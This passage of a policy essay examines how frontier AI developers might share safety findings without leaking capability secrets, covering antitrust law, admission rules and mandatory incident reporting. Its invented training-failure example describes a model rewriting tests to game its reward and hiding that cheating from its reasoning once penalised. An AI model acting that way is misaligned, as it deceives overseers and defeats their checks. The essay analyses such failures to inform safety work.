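The steward's role would be the easiest part for AI developers to copy. The steward could tell members the cause of an incident without giving names. Other members could then ask for more details in confidence, and the developer that reported the incident could release the rest once the model was retired. Members should also be able to search the findings on their own computers, because a search for a particular failure may reveal that the developer searching has the same problem.

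Federated learning could help developers train a shared filter for jailbreaks without showing each other their users' conversations. MELLODDY's results suggest that the gain would not be large if each developer already has a good filter.

In eTOX, companies contributed about 150 compounds each on average, so a masked result could have come from many different compounds. Leaving out names would hide less in a club of six, where a description of what an AI model did might be enough to identify the model.

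Toxicity studies are also much more uniform than AI safety findings. Many follow international guidelines, and the FDA has required a standard data format for new drug submissions since December 2016. Even so, by March 2014 eTOX's curators had collected 18,808 synonyms for 848 standard terms describing tissue damage and similar findings. A steward for AI findings would have even more terminology to reconcile.

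Toxicology data also stay useful for longer than jailbreaks, which may be useless by the time they are no longer sensitive. A 20-year-old rat study can still help a company understand a new compound.

Finally, drug companies expect some compounds to fail in animals, before any patient takes them. An AI developer whose model has broken into another company's systems, however, has already affected an outsider. Removing the model's name from the report would do little to reduce the developer's legal exposure if the victim could still recognise the incident.

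## Can safety findings be separated from capability secrets?

An AI developer would like to share its safety findings without revealing capability secrets, meaning knowledge that would help a rival build a stronger or cheaper AI system. A drug company can share a compound's effects on rats while hiding its structure, because researchers record the two separately. How cleanly an AI developer can remove capability secrets from a safety finding depends on the kind of finding.

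### What a rival could learn from each kind of finding

The table sorts findings from the least revealing to the most. A model's architecture is the way its builders have arranged its parts.

| Finding | What a rival could learn | Can the developer remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack patterns and indicators | Almost nothing about architecture or training data, though an attempted theft may show that an unreleased model exists | Yes, by leaving out the target |
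| Jailbreaks and fixes | Little from a jailbreak of a model already on sale, but a fix may show how filters work or which examples the developer trained on | Usually, though rivals then have to design their own fix |
| Evaluation sets and results | Which abilities the developer is watching, how to get the best performance from a model, and how strong an unreleased model is | Partly, because results can wait until the model is on sale |
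| Failures in training or internal use | Training tasks, how the developer scores them, which work it has automated, and when its next model may be ready | Partly |
| Methods that make models both safer and more capable | The method itself, and perhaps the architecture or data it depends on | No |

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain why evaluations can help a rival even though measuring a model doesn't improve it. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers look for ways to get the best performance out of it. One such technique was to tell the model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Some developers now include this testing technique in the standing instructions of their reasoning models. A numerical test of a dangerous ability can also serve as a target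 for someone trying to build that ability.

Bucknall and colleagues write about rival governments, but the technical risks are much the same for rival firms. They consider it less risky to share general testing software and tests for problems such as false or biased content.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback improves both safety and performance. People compare a model's answers, and training then favours the kind they prefer. A developer that discovered a method like this today couldn't share the safety benefit without also giving competitors the performance benefit, because both come from the same procedure.

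### One training failure in three versions

Failures in training are harder to sort, because a developer can describe the same event in more or less detail. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a developer finds that its model has learned to cheat. It could send the other members any of three reports, all invented here:

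- Full version: A model due for release in the spring learned to pass programming tasks by rewriting the tests that scored its work. The report lists where the tasks came from, the proportions in which the developer mixed them, the formula that turned test results into a score, and the number of training steps before the cheating began. When the developer penalised the model for mentioning the cheating in its written reasoning, the model stopped mentioning it but kept cheating. Locking the test files stopped most of the cheating, and a new scoring formula stopped the rest.
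- Trimmed version: A model in training learned to pass programming tasks by rewriting the tests. Penalising it for mentioning the cheating only hid the problem. Locking the test files stopped most of it. Other developers should search their training records for attempts that changed a test file.
- One-line version: Models in training may exploit flaws in the way a developer scores their work.

The full version keeps all the safety value, but it also gives rivals part of a training recipe and a release date.

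Recipients of the trimmed version can't reproduce the failure and don't learn when it is likely to start. They also don't get the new scoring formula, which matters for tasks that have no test files to lock, such as essays that another model grades.

Reducing a safety finding to one line can remove most of the useful information. For example, most developers know that models can exploit flaws in how they are scored, but they may not know that penalizing this cheating can hide it without stopping it. A developer that tried the penalty could wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

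The loss can be measured in days of work. Suppose a recipient trains its models on 40 sets of tasks, and an engineer needs two days to check each set. With the full version, the recipient can narrow the search to the three sets that resemble the ones in the report, which takes six days. With the trimmed version, it has to check all 15 sets of programming tasks, which takes 30 days. With the one-line version, it would have to check all 40 sets, which would take 80 days, without knowing what to look for. Trimming the report therefore adds 24 days of work for each recipient, a much smaller loss than never hearing about the fault.

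Trimming also makes a report harder to trust. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, call this the bundling problem. A fact often comes attached to others that its owner would rather keep private, and people may not believe the fact on its own. If you cut your date of birth out of your driving licence, you hide your address, but a bar won't accept the piece as proof of age. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) adds the edit problem, in which a recipient can't tell whether the sender altered information before passing it on. A rival that receives a trimmed report can't tell whether the developer left out only its secrets or also left out the cause of the failure, as a member that wanted to share little might do.

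### Limiting use instead of content

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets members avoid some of this trimming by limiting what recipients may do with a finding. The Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses: detecting threats, planning for incidents, monitoring for misuse, repairing weaknesses in a member's own systems, improving safeguards, evaluating models, safety research, writing internal safety guidance, and "safe development of models". Most entries repeat that the use must be for safety or security only.

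If members obeyed these limits perfectly, a developer could send the full version of its report and lose only the secrecy of its release date. But a sender can't control what recipients do with information once they have it. Trask and colleagues call this the copy problem and doubt that anyone can fully solve it, though legal and technical measures can reduce the harm.

The last of the nine uses shows why safety findings are hard to separate from capability secrets. It lets members use findings to inform "safety-specific" development practices, such as generating artificial examples to train a known fault out of a model. A recipient's training team could read the scoring formula in the full version and change its own formula to prevent cheating, but the same people would still know the other company's formula when they next tried to make their model better at programming.

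It would be very hard to prove that a recipient had misused a formula in a safety report. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a recipient will misuse the formula, and that if it does, it will certainly adopt something similar within a year. Suppose an honest recipient has a 30 per cent chance of arriving at a similar formula by itself, from published research or its own experiments. If the recipient does adopt one, the chance that it misused the report is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30), or about 27 per cent. Even after seeing a rival adopt a similar formula, the giver would have to conclude that the rival was probably innocent.

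The recipient would find it just as hard to show that it had not taken the idea. Dated records of its experiments might show that it had the idea first, but those records are full of its own capability secrets. Researchers may also forget where they first came across an idea.

The use of shared datasets is somewhat easier to police. A developer could include a few distinctive, harmless examples in a shared set and later check whether a rival's model had memorised them. This works only if the rival trained directly on the data, and it does not protect ideas.

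The Forum's brief describes no method for detecting misuse, although the unpublished agreement may contain one. According to the brief, the Forum brings together the teams that build technical solutions to the relevant risks, which should get faults fixed faster than sending reports to a policy office would. But for faults in training, those teams may include the people best able to use a safety finding to build a stronger model.

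### Limiting who reads a finding

An exchange can also restrict who sees a report, and cybersecurity teams already have standard labels for this. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from an international association of incident-response teams, defines four:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know; "amber+strict" excludes the clients |
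| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels are easy to use, and a sender can add further restrictions on sharing. But a red label on the full version would stop a researcher from telling the engineer who has to lock the test files. An amber label would allow this, and the company would decide who else needed to know. Amber information is meant to protect the recipient and its clients, so a team working only on a stronger model shouldn't receive it, but the sender couldn't see who had read it.

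FIRST contrasts its protocol with the Chatham House Rule, under which people at a meeting may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. That rule protects the speaker's reputation but lets listeners use any capability secret they hear.

A separate reading team would go further than a label. A few named safety staff would read each full report and give their colleagues only instructions, such as to lock the test files. METR, a non-profit that tests unreleased models for several developers, describes similar precautions in *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Only the researchers involved in testing a model can see what it writes. They refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which developer made it, and they keep a separate, secret copy of the testing code for each evaluation.

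These precautions suit METR because its staff don't build competing models. At a developer, the reading team would work for the company that could profit from the secret, and its members might later move to other teams. Instructions without reasons also work better for some faults than others. An engineer can block a jailbreak without knowing who found it or how, but changing a scoring formula usually requires understanding why the old one failed.

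### Anonymity among six members

Removing the contributor's name from a report protects the contributor much less in a group of six members than in a large pool such as eTOX. Each recipient knows that it didn't write the report, so it starts with only five candidates. If each detail in the report rules out about half of the remaining candidates, two details will leave one or two.

Members can expose each other without meaning to. If a journalist asks all six about a rumoured failure and five truthfully deny it, the journalist can infer that it happened at the sixth. METR warns its staff in its policy that "confirming we don't have access to something" is an easy mistake to make, because it reveals information by exclusion. The Forum's members could agree never to comment on such questions, but a member with nothing to hide would be tempted to break the agreement whenever the press suspected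 that member.

Anonymity also protects only some secrets. News of a planned spring release would be less useful to a rival that didn't know which company was planning it, but a scoring formula is just as useful without a name on it.

### A steward that releases only lessons

A data steward could read the full findings and send members a safer version. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a draft plan for such a body, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other organisations published it for comment in August. The exchange would confidentially collect accounts of incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures, and publish guidance. Its precedent is a NASA programme that takes confidential reports about aviation safety.

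The plan also suggests publishing reusable tests and detection rules, which may be the most promising way to separate a safety finding from a secret. In the training example, the steward could write a small program that tries to alter the test files in each set of tasks and reports where it succeeds. Any member could run the program on its own computers and find the fault without learning how anyone else trains its models or having to trust a trimmed report. But the program would find only the kind of cheating the steward already knew about.

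A steward can also check whether a developer's summary matches the evidence behind it, as METR did in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 staff it surveyed thought its Claude Opus 4.6 model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Non-public correspondence showed that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR raised this and expected Anthropic to correct its report. The final review contained no redactions, although Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

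METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. METR objected mainly to the reasoning and to the survey's design, such as the use of "<50% chance" as the lowest possible answer, and had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence. The case therefore supports the view that safety findings can be separated from capability secrets somewhat more than it counts against it, though it concerns an argument that a model is safe rather than a report of a failure.

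METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a broader plan to assess the risk at each developer and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. Combining results hides developers' identities better than removing names does, but there are so few developers that an unusual result could still reveal which company it came from.

Trask and colleagues warn that an overseer knows more than anyone it oversees and could misuse that knowledge, which they call the recursive oversight problem. Attackers could also steal that knowledge. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of its credit, and that in May attackers probed its systems, including a failed attempt to reach internal data. Neither incident did much damage, but a steward that held training reports from all six of the Forum's members would be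 a more attractive target than any one of them. The steward could reduce the danger by deleting each full report after writing the lesson, though it could then no longer check the lesson against the original.

### Where to draw the boundary

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a boundary for a similar problem. The British and American governments' AI safety institutes learn things from developers that institutes in other countries would like to know. Thurnherr asks whether each kind of information is sensitive or proprietary, and whether it could advance capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked. The answers produce three tiers:

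- "No Brainers", to share by default, include standards for evaluation and risk management, definitions of an incident, testing software, and lessons about running an institute.
- The "Gray Area", to decide case by case, includes early safety research, detailed evaluation methods, forecasts, and test results that the institutes share after a model's release.
- "High Trust" information, to withhold by default but perhaps share with a particular ally, includes test results from before release, reports of cyberattacks on developers, and "extensive development process knowledge".

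The three versions of the training failure would probably fall into three tiers. The full version contains development knowledge, the trimmed version resembles early safety research, and the one-line version is safe to share by default. A club that sorted findings only by subject would therefore either release too much or withhold the whole report. Sorting the details within each report would work better.

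The default tier also contains very little of what a safety exchange is meant to share. Standards and definitions help members understand each other's findings, but they don't include warnings about faults. Cyberattacks are in the most restricted tier because a detailed report could show thieves where a developer is weak, even though signs of an attack reveal little about how a model works. Six firms that already face the same thieves might reasonably share more with each other than two governments would share with a large network.

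One argument that separation is feasible is that urgent findings often concern something outside the model, such as an attacker or a contractor's badly configured network. The most helpful warning in the summer of 2026 would have been that supposedly sealed tests were open to the internet, which would have revealed no capability secret. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, the exchange has also protected members' intellectual property, but the update gives no details that would let an outsider judge this.

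Much more hostile rivals have shared safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues say this happened partly because the early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information.

The opposing view is that the most valuable findings explain why models misbehave, and that this knowledge also helps developers build better ones. Thurnherr notes that research that makes AI systems safer also makes them more reliable, so the line between safety and capability research is hard to draw. The training example fits this view. A model that can't cheat on its tests has to learn to program, so fixing the fault makes the product stronger as well as safer. An agent that stays within its instructions is also easier to sell.

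This is a good reason to expect developers to guard their best training methods, but a weaker reason for them to withhold every finding about training. The trimmed report still contained the warning, the search instruction and most of the fix, and applying the steward's test might have preserved nearly as much. Developers also have an incentive to call a finding inseparable when it is merely embarrassing, and only someone who has read the full version can tell the difference.

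When a method improves both safety and performance, a developer may only be able to limit the competitive advantage it loses from sharing the method by waiting. It could disclose the method once its next model no longer depends on it. But by then, rivals may be training their models so differently that the method no longer makes them safer.

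## What does competition law allow the club to share, and whom may it exclude?

Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, limits what rivals may agree on and sometimes what they may tell each other. For example, a full report of a training failure might contain both a scoring formula and a release date. The developer wants to keep the formula secret, but the date could get everyone who sends or receives it into legal trouble. Competition law also limits how a club of rivals may treat firms that want to join or stay.

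### Why exchanges among competitors attract scrutiny

Firms that know each other's plans can compete less without agreeing to do so. Suppose a developer charges 10 million subscribers $20 a month and plans to cut the price to $15 in March, when it expects a competitor to release a better model. The competitor then tells the exchange that its model has learned to cheat on programming tests and won't be ready until September. The first developer can now delay its price cut by six months, which would cost its subscribers $300 million. The competitor could have left out the date without making its warning about cheating any less useful.

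The main US statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, meaning they don't ask whether the agreement did any harm. They judge others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to an exchange of technical findings. An agreement to slow AI development is riskier, because a court could treat it as a limit on output.

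A safety motive is a weak defence for an agreement that restrains competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because firms can't justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

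An analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, puts vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques on the safer side of the line. Model capabilities, release timing and training investment are closer to the competitive side. The same finding can include both:

| Finding | Technical part, safer to share | Commercial part, riskier to share |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from a test | The cause and how to check for it | Which launch the investigation will delay |
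| Jailbreak | The prompt and a filter that blocks it | What the filter costs to run and whether prices will rise |
| Misuse | Technical traces of the attacker | Lists of ordinary customers |
| Dangerous ability | A test that detects it | How strong an unreleased model is and when it will go on sale |

Dangerous abilities, which the Forum's agreement covers, are the hardest to divide this way.

### US guidance and the 2015 Act

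In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They distinguished such information from data on prices, costs, customers, output and strategic plans. But the statement covers only how the two agencies intend to enforce the law. Courts may find it persuasive, as Mondaq notes, but states and private plaintiffs can still sue, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its losses.

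The agencies also had broader guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. They withdrew these in December 2024 and hadn't replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

Congress gave firms stronger protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under it, private organisations don't violate antitrust law by exchanging cyber-threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose. The Act doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or future competitive plans.

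The exemption fits some AI findings better than others. It would easily cover signs of an attempt to steal a model. Its coverage of jailbreaks is less certain, because the Act excludes conduct that only violates a consumer product's terms of service, and someone who persuades a chatbot to ignore its safeguards may have done only that. The exemption seems to fit least well when a model learns to cheat in training, because there is no attacker.

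The exemption may also run out soon. Congress has let the Act lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026), and the latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035 (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). Renewal is stalled in the Senate, where committee chairman Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A lapse doesn't make sharing illegal, but firms can no longer be sure of a defence, and their lawyers may tell them to wait.

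### The proposed exemption for frontier AI

In the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, U.S. Representative Bob Latta of Ohio proposed an exemption for AI worded very similarly to the 2015 Act. It would let organisations exchange information about a covered AI security risk in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose. They could also exchange information to coordinate strategies for reducing such risks through delay.

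The provision on exchanging information would remove much of the doubt about sharing information on jailbreaks and escapes, depending on which risks are covered. The provision on delay goes well beyond the 2015 Act because it would protect talks about timing, which come closest to an agreement to limit output.

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) introduced a related bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Google and Health-ISAC supported it, according to a release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill, as Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

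None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. Supporters will have to reintroduce any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but it isn't clear what they will do about AI.

### The waiver dispute

In his September essay, Amodei said the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane also thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic didn't need a waiver to talk about safety, The Indian Express reports.

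The two companies were partly discussing different things. Amodei's proposal included common limits on development, such as a cap on the computing power used in training, while Lehane was defending conversations about safety. Existing law probably allows developers to exchange safety findings, so OpenAI's position is stronger on the Forum's exchange. Common limits on development would need much more legal protection.

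Federal officials were sceptical of an exemption but open to talks. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He feared that regulation would protect them from new competitors, but said this was his personal opinion.

Two days later, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust section, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. He said nobody had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The administration was also considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump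 Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies and isn't in the Forum, so it has its own interest in the outcome. But firms that set a safety standard together could choose one they already meet but a smaller rival can't afford to meet.

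On 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). They claim that the chief executives' public replies to Amodei's essay amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they don't object to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking the government for an exemption. The suit therefore doesn't target the sharing of safety findings. But the plaintiffs filed it only six days after the essay appeared, and it will probably make lawyers at all four companies more careful about what staff tell competitors.

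In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement.

Just Security objects that such letters often take months, which is too slow when firms need to collaborate urgently. This matters less for a standing exchange, which could submit its rules once and then share findings under them for years. A letter wouldn't prevent private lawsuits, but it would help reduce the fear of antitrust action, which may deter collaboration even when it is unfounded, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). Developers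 had some reason for that fear. In April 2026, after reports that they were sharing signs of model copying, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief said such collaboration was "something that we monitor" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

### The European Union

EU law forbids agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and enforcers don't have to prove a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior Commission official, discussing pricing algorithms, stressed that an exchange of information can be enough. An arrangement that restricts competition is still lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate it. Firms generally must judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions.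 A separate regulation exempts some joint research by competitors with a combined market share of up to 25 per cent, but passing on a finding isn't joint research. A technical warning with no dates, prices or product plans should carry little risk under EU or US law.

### When a club may keep competitors out

The Supreme Court considered a closed information club in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative through which more than 1,200 newspapers shared news. Members couldn't pass its news to outsiders, and a member could make it very hard for a local competitor to join by objecting. The applicant then needed a majority vote of the membership and had to pay 10 per cent of everything AP had collected since 1900 from the newspapers it would compete with. Applicants that didn't compete with a member faced neither requirement.

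The Court upheld an order against these rules, even though newspapers could also get news from other agencies. AP could still set conditions for joining, but it could no longer let members keep their competitors out. Its rules also had to state that it wouldn't consider how admitting a newspaper would affect competition with existing members.

An AI exchange would have difficulty with this, because almost any applicant competes with every member. One economic reason for keeping a club small was to avoid helping rivals, but that is a dangerous reason to give in court. Excluding applicants because they might leak information is much easier to defend.

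A joining fee like AP's would also become a higher barrier each year. Suppose six members each supply 20 findings a year, and a newcomer has to supply 10 per cent of the total so far. A newcomer joining after one year would owe 12 findings, and one joining after ten years would owe 120. An ordinary member takes six years to produce that many, and many of the old jailbreaks the newcomer received in return would no longer work. PayNet, the credit bureau for equipment lenders, asked newcomers only for their own past records, so a young lender had little to hand over.

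### Expelling a member

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) concerned a cooperative through which about 100 office-supply shops bought their stock. In 1978 it expelled a member, Pacific, without notice, a hearing or an explanation at the time. Pacific believed it was expelled because its wholesale business competed with the cooperative, while the cooperative said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership. Pacific could still buy at the same prices but lost its share of the cooperative's profits, about $10,000 that year.

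An appeals court held that the expulsion was illegal per se because Pacific had no chance to defend itself. The Supreme Court disagreed. A cooperative needs to set and enforce reasonable rules, so courts should usually judge an expulsion by the rule of reason. For an expulsion to be illegal per se, the member has to show at least that the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something firms need to compete.

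A safety exchange could therefore expel a member for free-riding, but the legal risk depends on how much the member needs the exchange. SpaceXAI sells its Grok models without belonging to the Forum, which suggests that membership isn't essential now. If banks and government departments bought only from members, an expelled developer could lose much of its business. The threat of expulsion would then deter free-riding better, but expulsion would also be harder to defend in court.

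### Admission rules, notice and appeal

Most rules that protect an exchange can also keep out a competitor:

| Rule | Why a club might want it | How it could bar an entrant |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum number of findings a year | It deters free-riding | A small developer may honestly have too few |
| Proof that the applicant can guard secrets | It reduces leaks | Only large firms may be able to afford the required certificates |
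| The ability to build frontier models | It selects firms likely to have useful findings | Startups that could use the warnings can't join |
| Approval by existing members | Members share more with firms they trust | Any member can try to block a rival |

The AP decision bears most directly on rules that let members approve applicants. An exchange could instead let an independent panel decide, using published criteria that also apply to existing members. A security test would be hard to defend if a founding member couldn't pass it.

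A rule that members must contribute a minimum number of findings is easier to defend if the club can show that it prevents free-riding and that no less restrictive rule would work. It would be difficult to show that no less restrictive rule would work, because the club could instead require members to search for problems and report what they find. A startup could meet that requirement even in a year when it found nothing, so fewer entrants would be excluded.

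The Court didn't require a hearing in the 1985 case, but a club that explains its decisions can more easily show that it was enforcing a rule rather than removing a competitor. Procedure may matter more if Congress grants an exemption. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Court ruled against an exchange that had cut off two firms' direct telephone lines to its members without notice or a hearing. The Court rejected the exchange's defense that federal law gave it the power to regulate its members.

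A reasonable procedure for a safety club would have these steps:

1. The club sends the member a written account of the suspected breach, with enough evidence to answer it.
2. The member has a fixed time to reply. UK lenders get 28 days under their data-sharing rules.
3. People who don't work for a competitor decide the case and give written reasons.
4. The member can appeal to a different panel, and an expelled member can reapply once it has corrected the fault.

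The evidence may contain other members' secrets, so the club might have to show some of it only to the accused member's outside lawyers.

Fair procedure also delays punishment. In the repeated six-firm game, a club that expelled a withholder after one year could deter any firm with a discount factor of at least 0.23. If the withholder kept its access during a further year of hearing and appeal, the minimum would rise to 0.48. With a three-month procedure it would be about 0.31, so the club should set short deadlines for itself as well as for the member. If the club had good evidence of a leak, it could suspend the member at once and hold the hearing soon afterwards, since waiting could expose the other members.

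The Forum admits only firms that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a rule that hasn't been tested in court. The rule plausibly serves safety, because such firms are the most likely to discover new dangers. But Just Security points out that no startups or smaller companies belong. If one of them sued, the Forum would be in a stronger position showing that the applicant had nothing relevant to share or couldn't keep a secret than showing only that it was small.

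## Does mandatory incident reporting weaken or strengthen voluntary sharing?

Competition law limits what AI developers may tell each other, while a growing number of other laws require them to report serious incidents to a government. Such a duty could weaken a voluntary exchange through crowding out, in which firms contribute less voluntarily because of a legal duty or because someone else contributes. It could also strengthen the exchange by removing some of a firm's reasons for staying silent.

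### How a duty could reduce sharing

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum warned that firms will "rationally limit what they share" if taking part in an exchange exposes them to reporting requirements. A law can have this effect without mentioning exchanges. For example, if it requires developers to report any failure they know to be serious, a developer that warns its rivals about a failure creates dated proof of what it knew.

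In the six-firm game, a firm gained 2.5 from sharing a finding, so it would share a near miss if doing so meant a loss of only 2. If sharing also carried a one-in-four chance of an investigation that meant a further loss of 4, the firm's expected loss would rise to 3 and it would not share the near miss.

A developer may also treat the legal minimum as enough. Suppose sharing a finding earns it goodwill worth 4 with officials and the public, which more than covers the loss of 3.5 in the original game. If filing the required reports earns 3 of that 4, sharing a further finding adds only 1, which no longer covers the loss, so the developer stops sharing voluntarily.

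The best-known theory of crowding out concerns money. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986) assumes that people divide their income between private spending and a public good, and care how much of the good there is in total but not who pays for it. If the government taxes each contributor no more than they already give, and spends the money on the same good, each contributor cuts their gift by the amount of the tax and the total doesn't change. The total rises if the government taxes a contributor more than they were giving, or taxes people who gave nothing.

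Suppose one firm has a budget of 100 and another has 40, and each tries to maximise the product of what it keeps and the size of a shared pool. If neither is required to contribute, the large firm gives 50 and the small one gives nothing.

| Legal duty | Large firm gives | Small firm gives | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Large firm must give at least 10 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Small firm must give at least 10 | 45 | 10 | 55 |
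| Large firm must give at least 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The theory fits information only loosely. A dollar of tax money can replace a donor's dollar, but a compulsory report about an agent's escape can't replace a voluntary report about a jailbreak. Compulsory reports also go to a government office, and unless that office passes on the lessons, other developers learn nothing new and have no reason to share less. The theory fits best if the government quickly publishes full accounts, because a developer can then let its rivals read them instead of sharing the information itself.

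### How a duty could increase sharing

A duty to report can lower the cost of sharing information, whereas Bergstrom and colleagues assume that giving costs the same with or without a duty. By the time a developer has filed a compulsory report, its engineers have written the account and its lawyers have cleared it. If that work and the legal exposure account for 4 of the total sharing cost of 6 in the six-firm game, sending rivals a copy costs only 2 more, which is less than the 2.5 it brings.

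Mandatory reporting therefore gives a firm less reason to withhold an incident from its competitors if it has to report the incident anyway, and more reason if it has to report only because it shared.

Mandatory reporting also reduces the disadvantage of going first. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that under voluntary reporting, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. If every developer has to report, a report no longer singles out the most candid one. A law can also set a common format, so an exchange need not negotiate its own. Firms may start sharing before any law passes if they believe legislators will otherwise compel them to.

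### Australia's credit data

Until March 2014, Australia's privacy law let lenders share only negative information about borrowers, such as defaults. After that, they could also share positive information, including whether a borrower had made each month's repayment.

The lenders' association, ARCA, wrote a reciprocity scheme much like the UK's, and the competition regulator, the ACCC, authorised its main rules in December 2015. According to the ACCC's *Draft Determination* (2020), a lender chose one of three tiers (negative, partial or comprehensive), supplied all its data at that tier and received data at the same tier. Its choice covered all its lines of lending, whereas a UK lender can choose separately for each. It also had to supply the same data to every credit bureau it dealt with. Penalties ranged from a warning to a period in a lower tier.

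ARCA designed these rules to stop free-riding, but they gave the largest banks little reason to join. The first four lenders to sign up were all small technology-based firms. BIIA's *Banks Are Quiet on Progress of Move to Comprehensive Credit Reporting* cites an official inquiry's finding that if Commonwealth Bank shared everything, other lenders would gain more from its data than it would from theirs, much like the lender with 80 of the 100 records in the earlier example. Banking Day's *Mixed feelings from lenders over expansion of comprehensive credit reporting* reported that none of the four major banks wanted a legal duty to share either.

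In its 2017 budget, the Australian government promised to make sharing credit data mandatory unless lenders were sharing 40 per cent of it by the end of the year. By November the figure was below 1 per cent, according to the Australian Treasury's *Mandating comprehensive credit reporting* (2017). The government then announced a mandate for the four major banks, which accounted for about 80 per cent of lending to households. The Australian Treasury (2018) blamed these banks for failing to provide the "critical mass" that would attract others.

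Parliament took more than three years to pass the law, but the banks didn't wait for it. The figures on participation come from the Australian Treasury's *Review of Australia’s Credit Reporting Framework* (2024):

| Year | Lenders sharing positive data | Accounts (millions) | Progress of the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 4 | 0.1 | Government announces it in November |
| 2018 | 19 | 11.7 | First bill |
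| 2019 | 34 | 21.5 | Second bill; last major bank finishes joining in September |
| 2020 | 43 | 22.0 | Second bill stalls in the Senate |
| 2021 | 62 | 23.0 | Law passes; banks must supply half their accounts |
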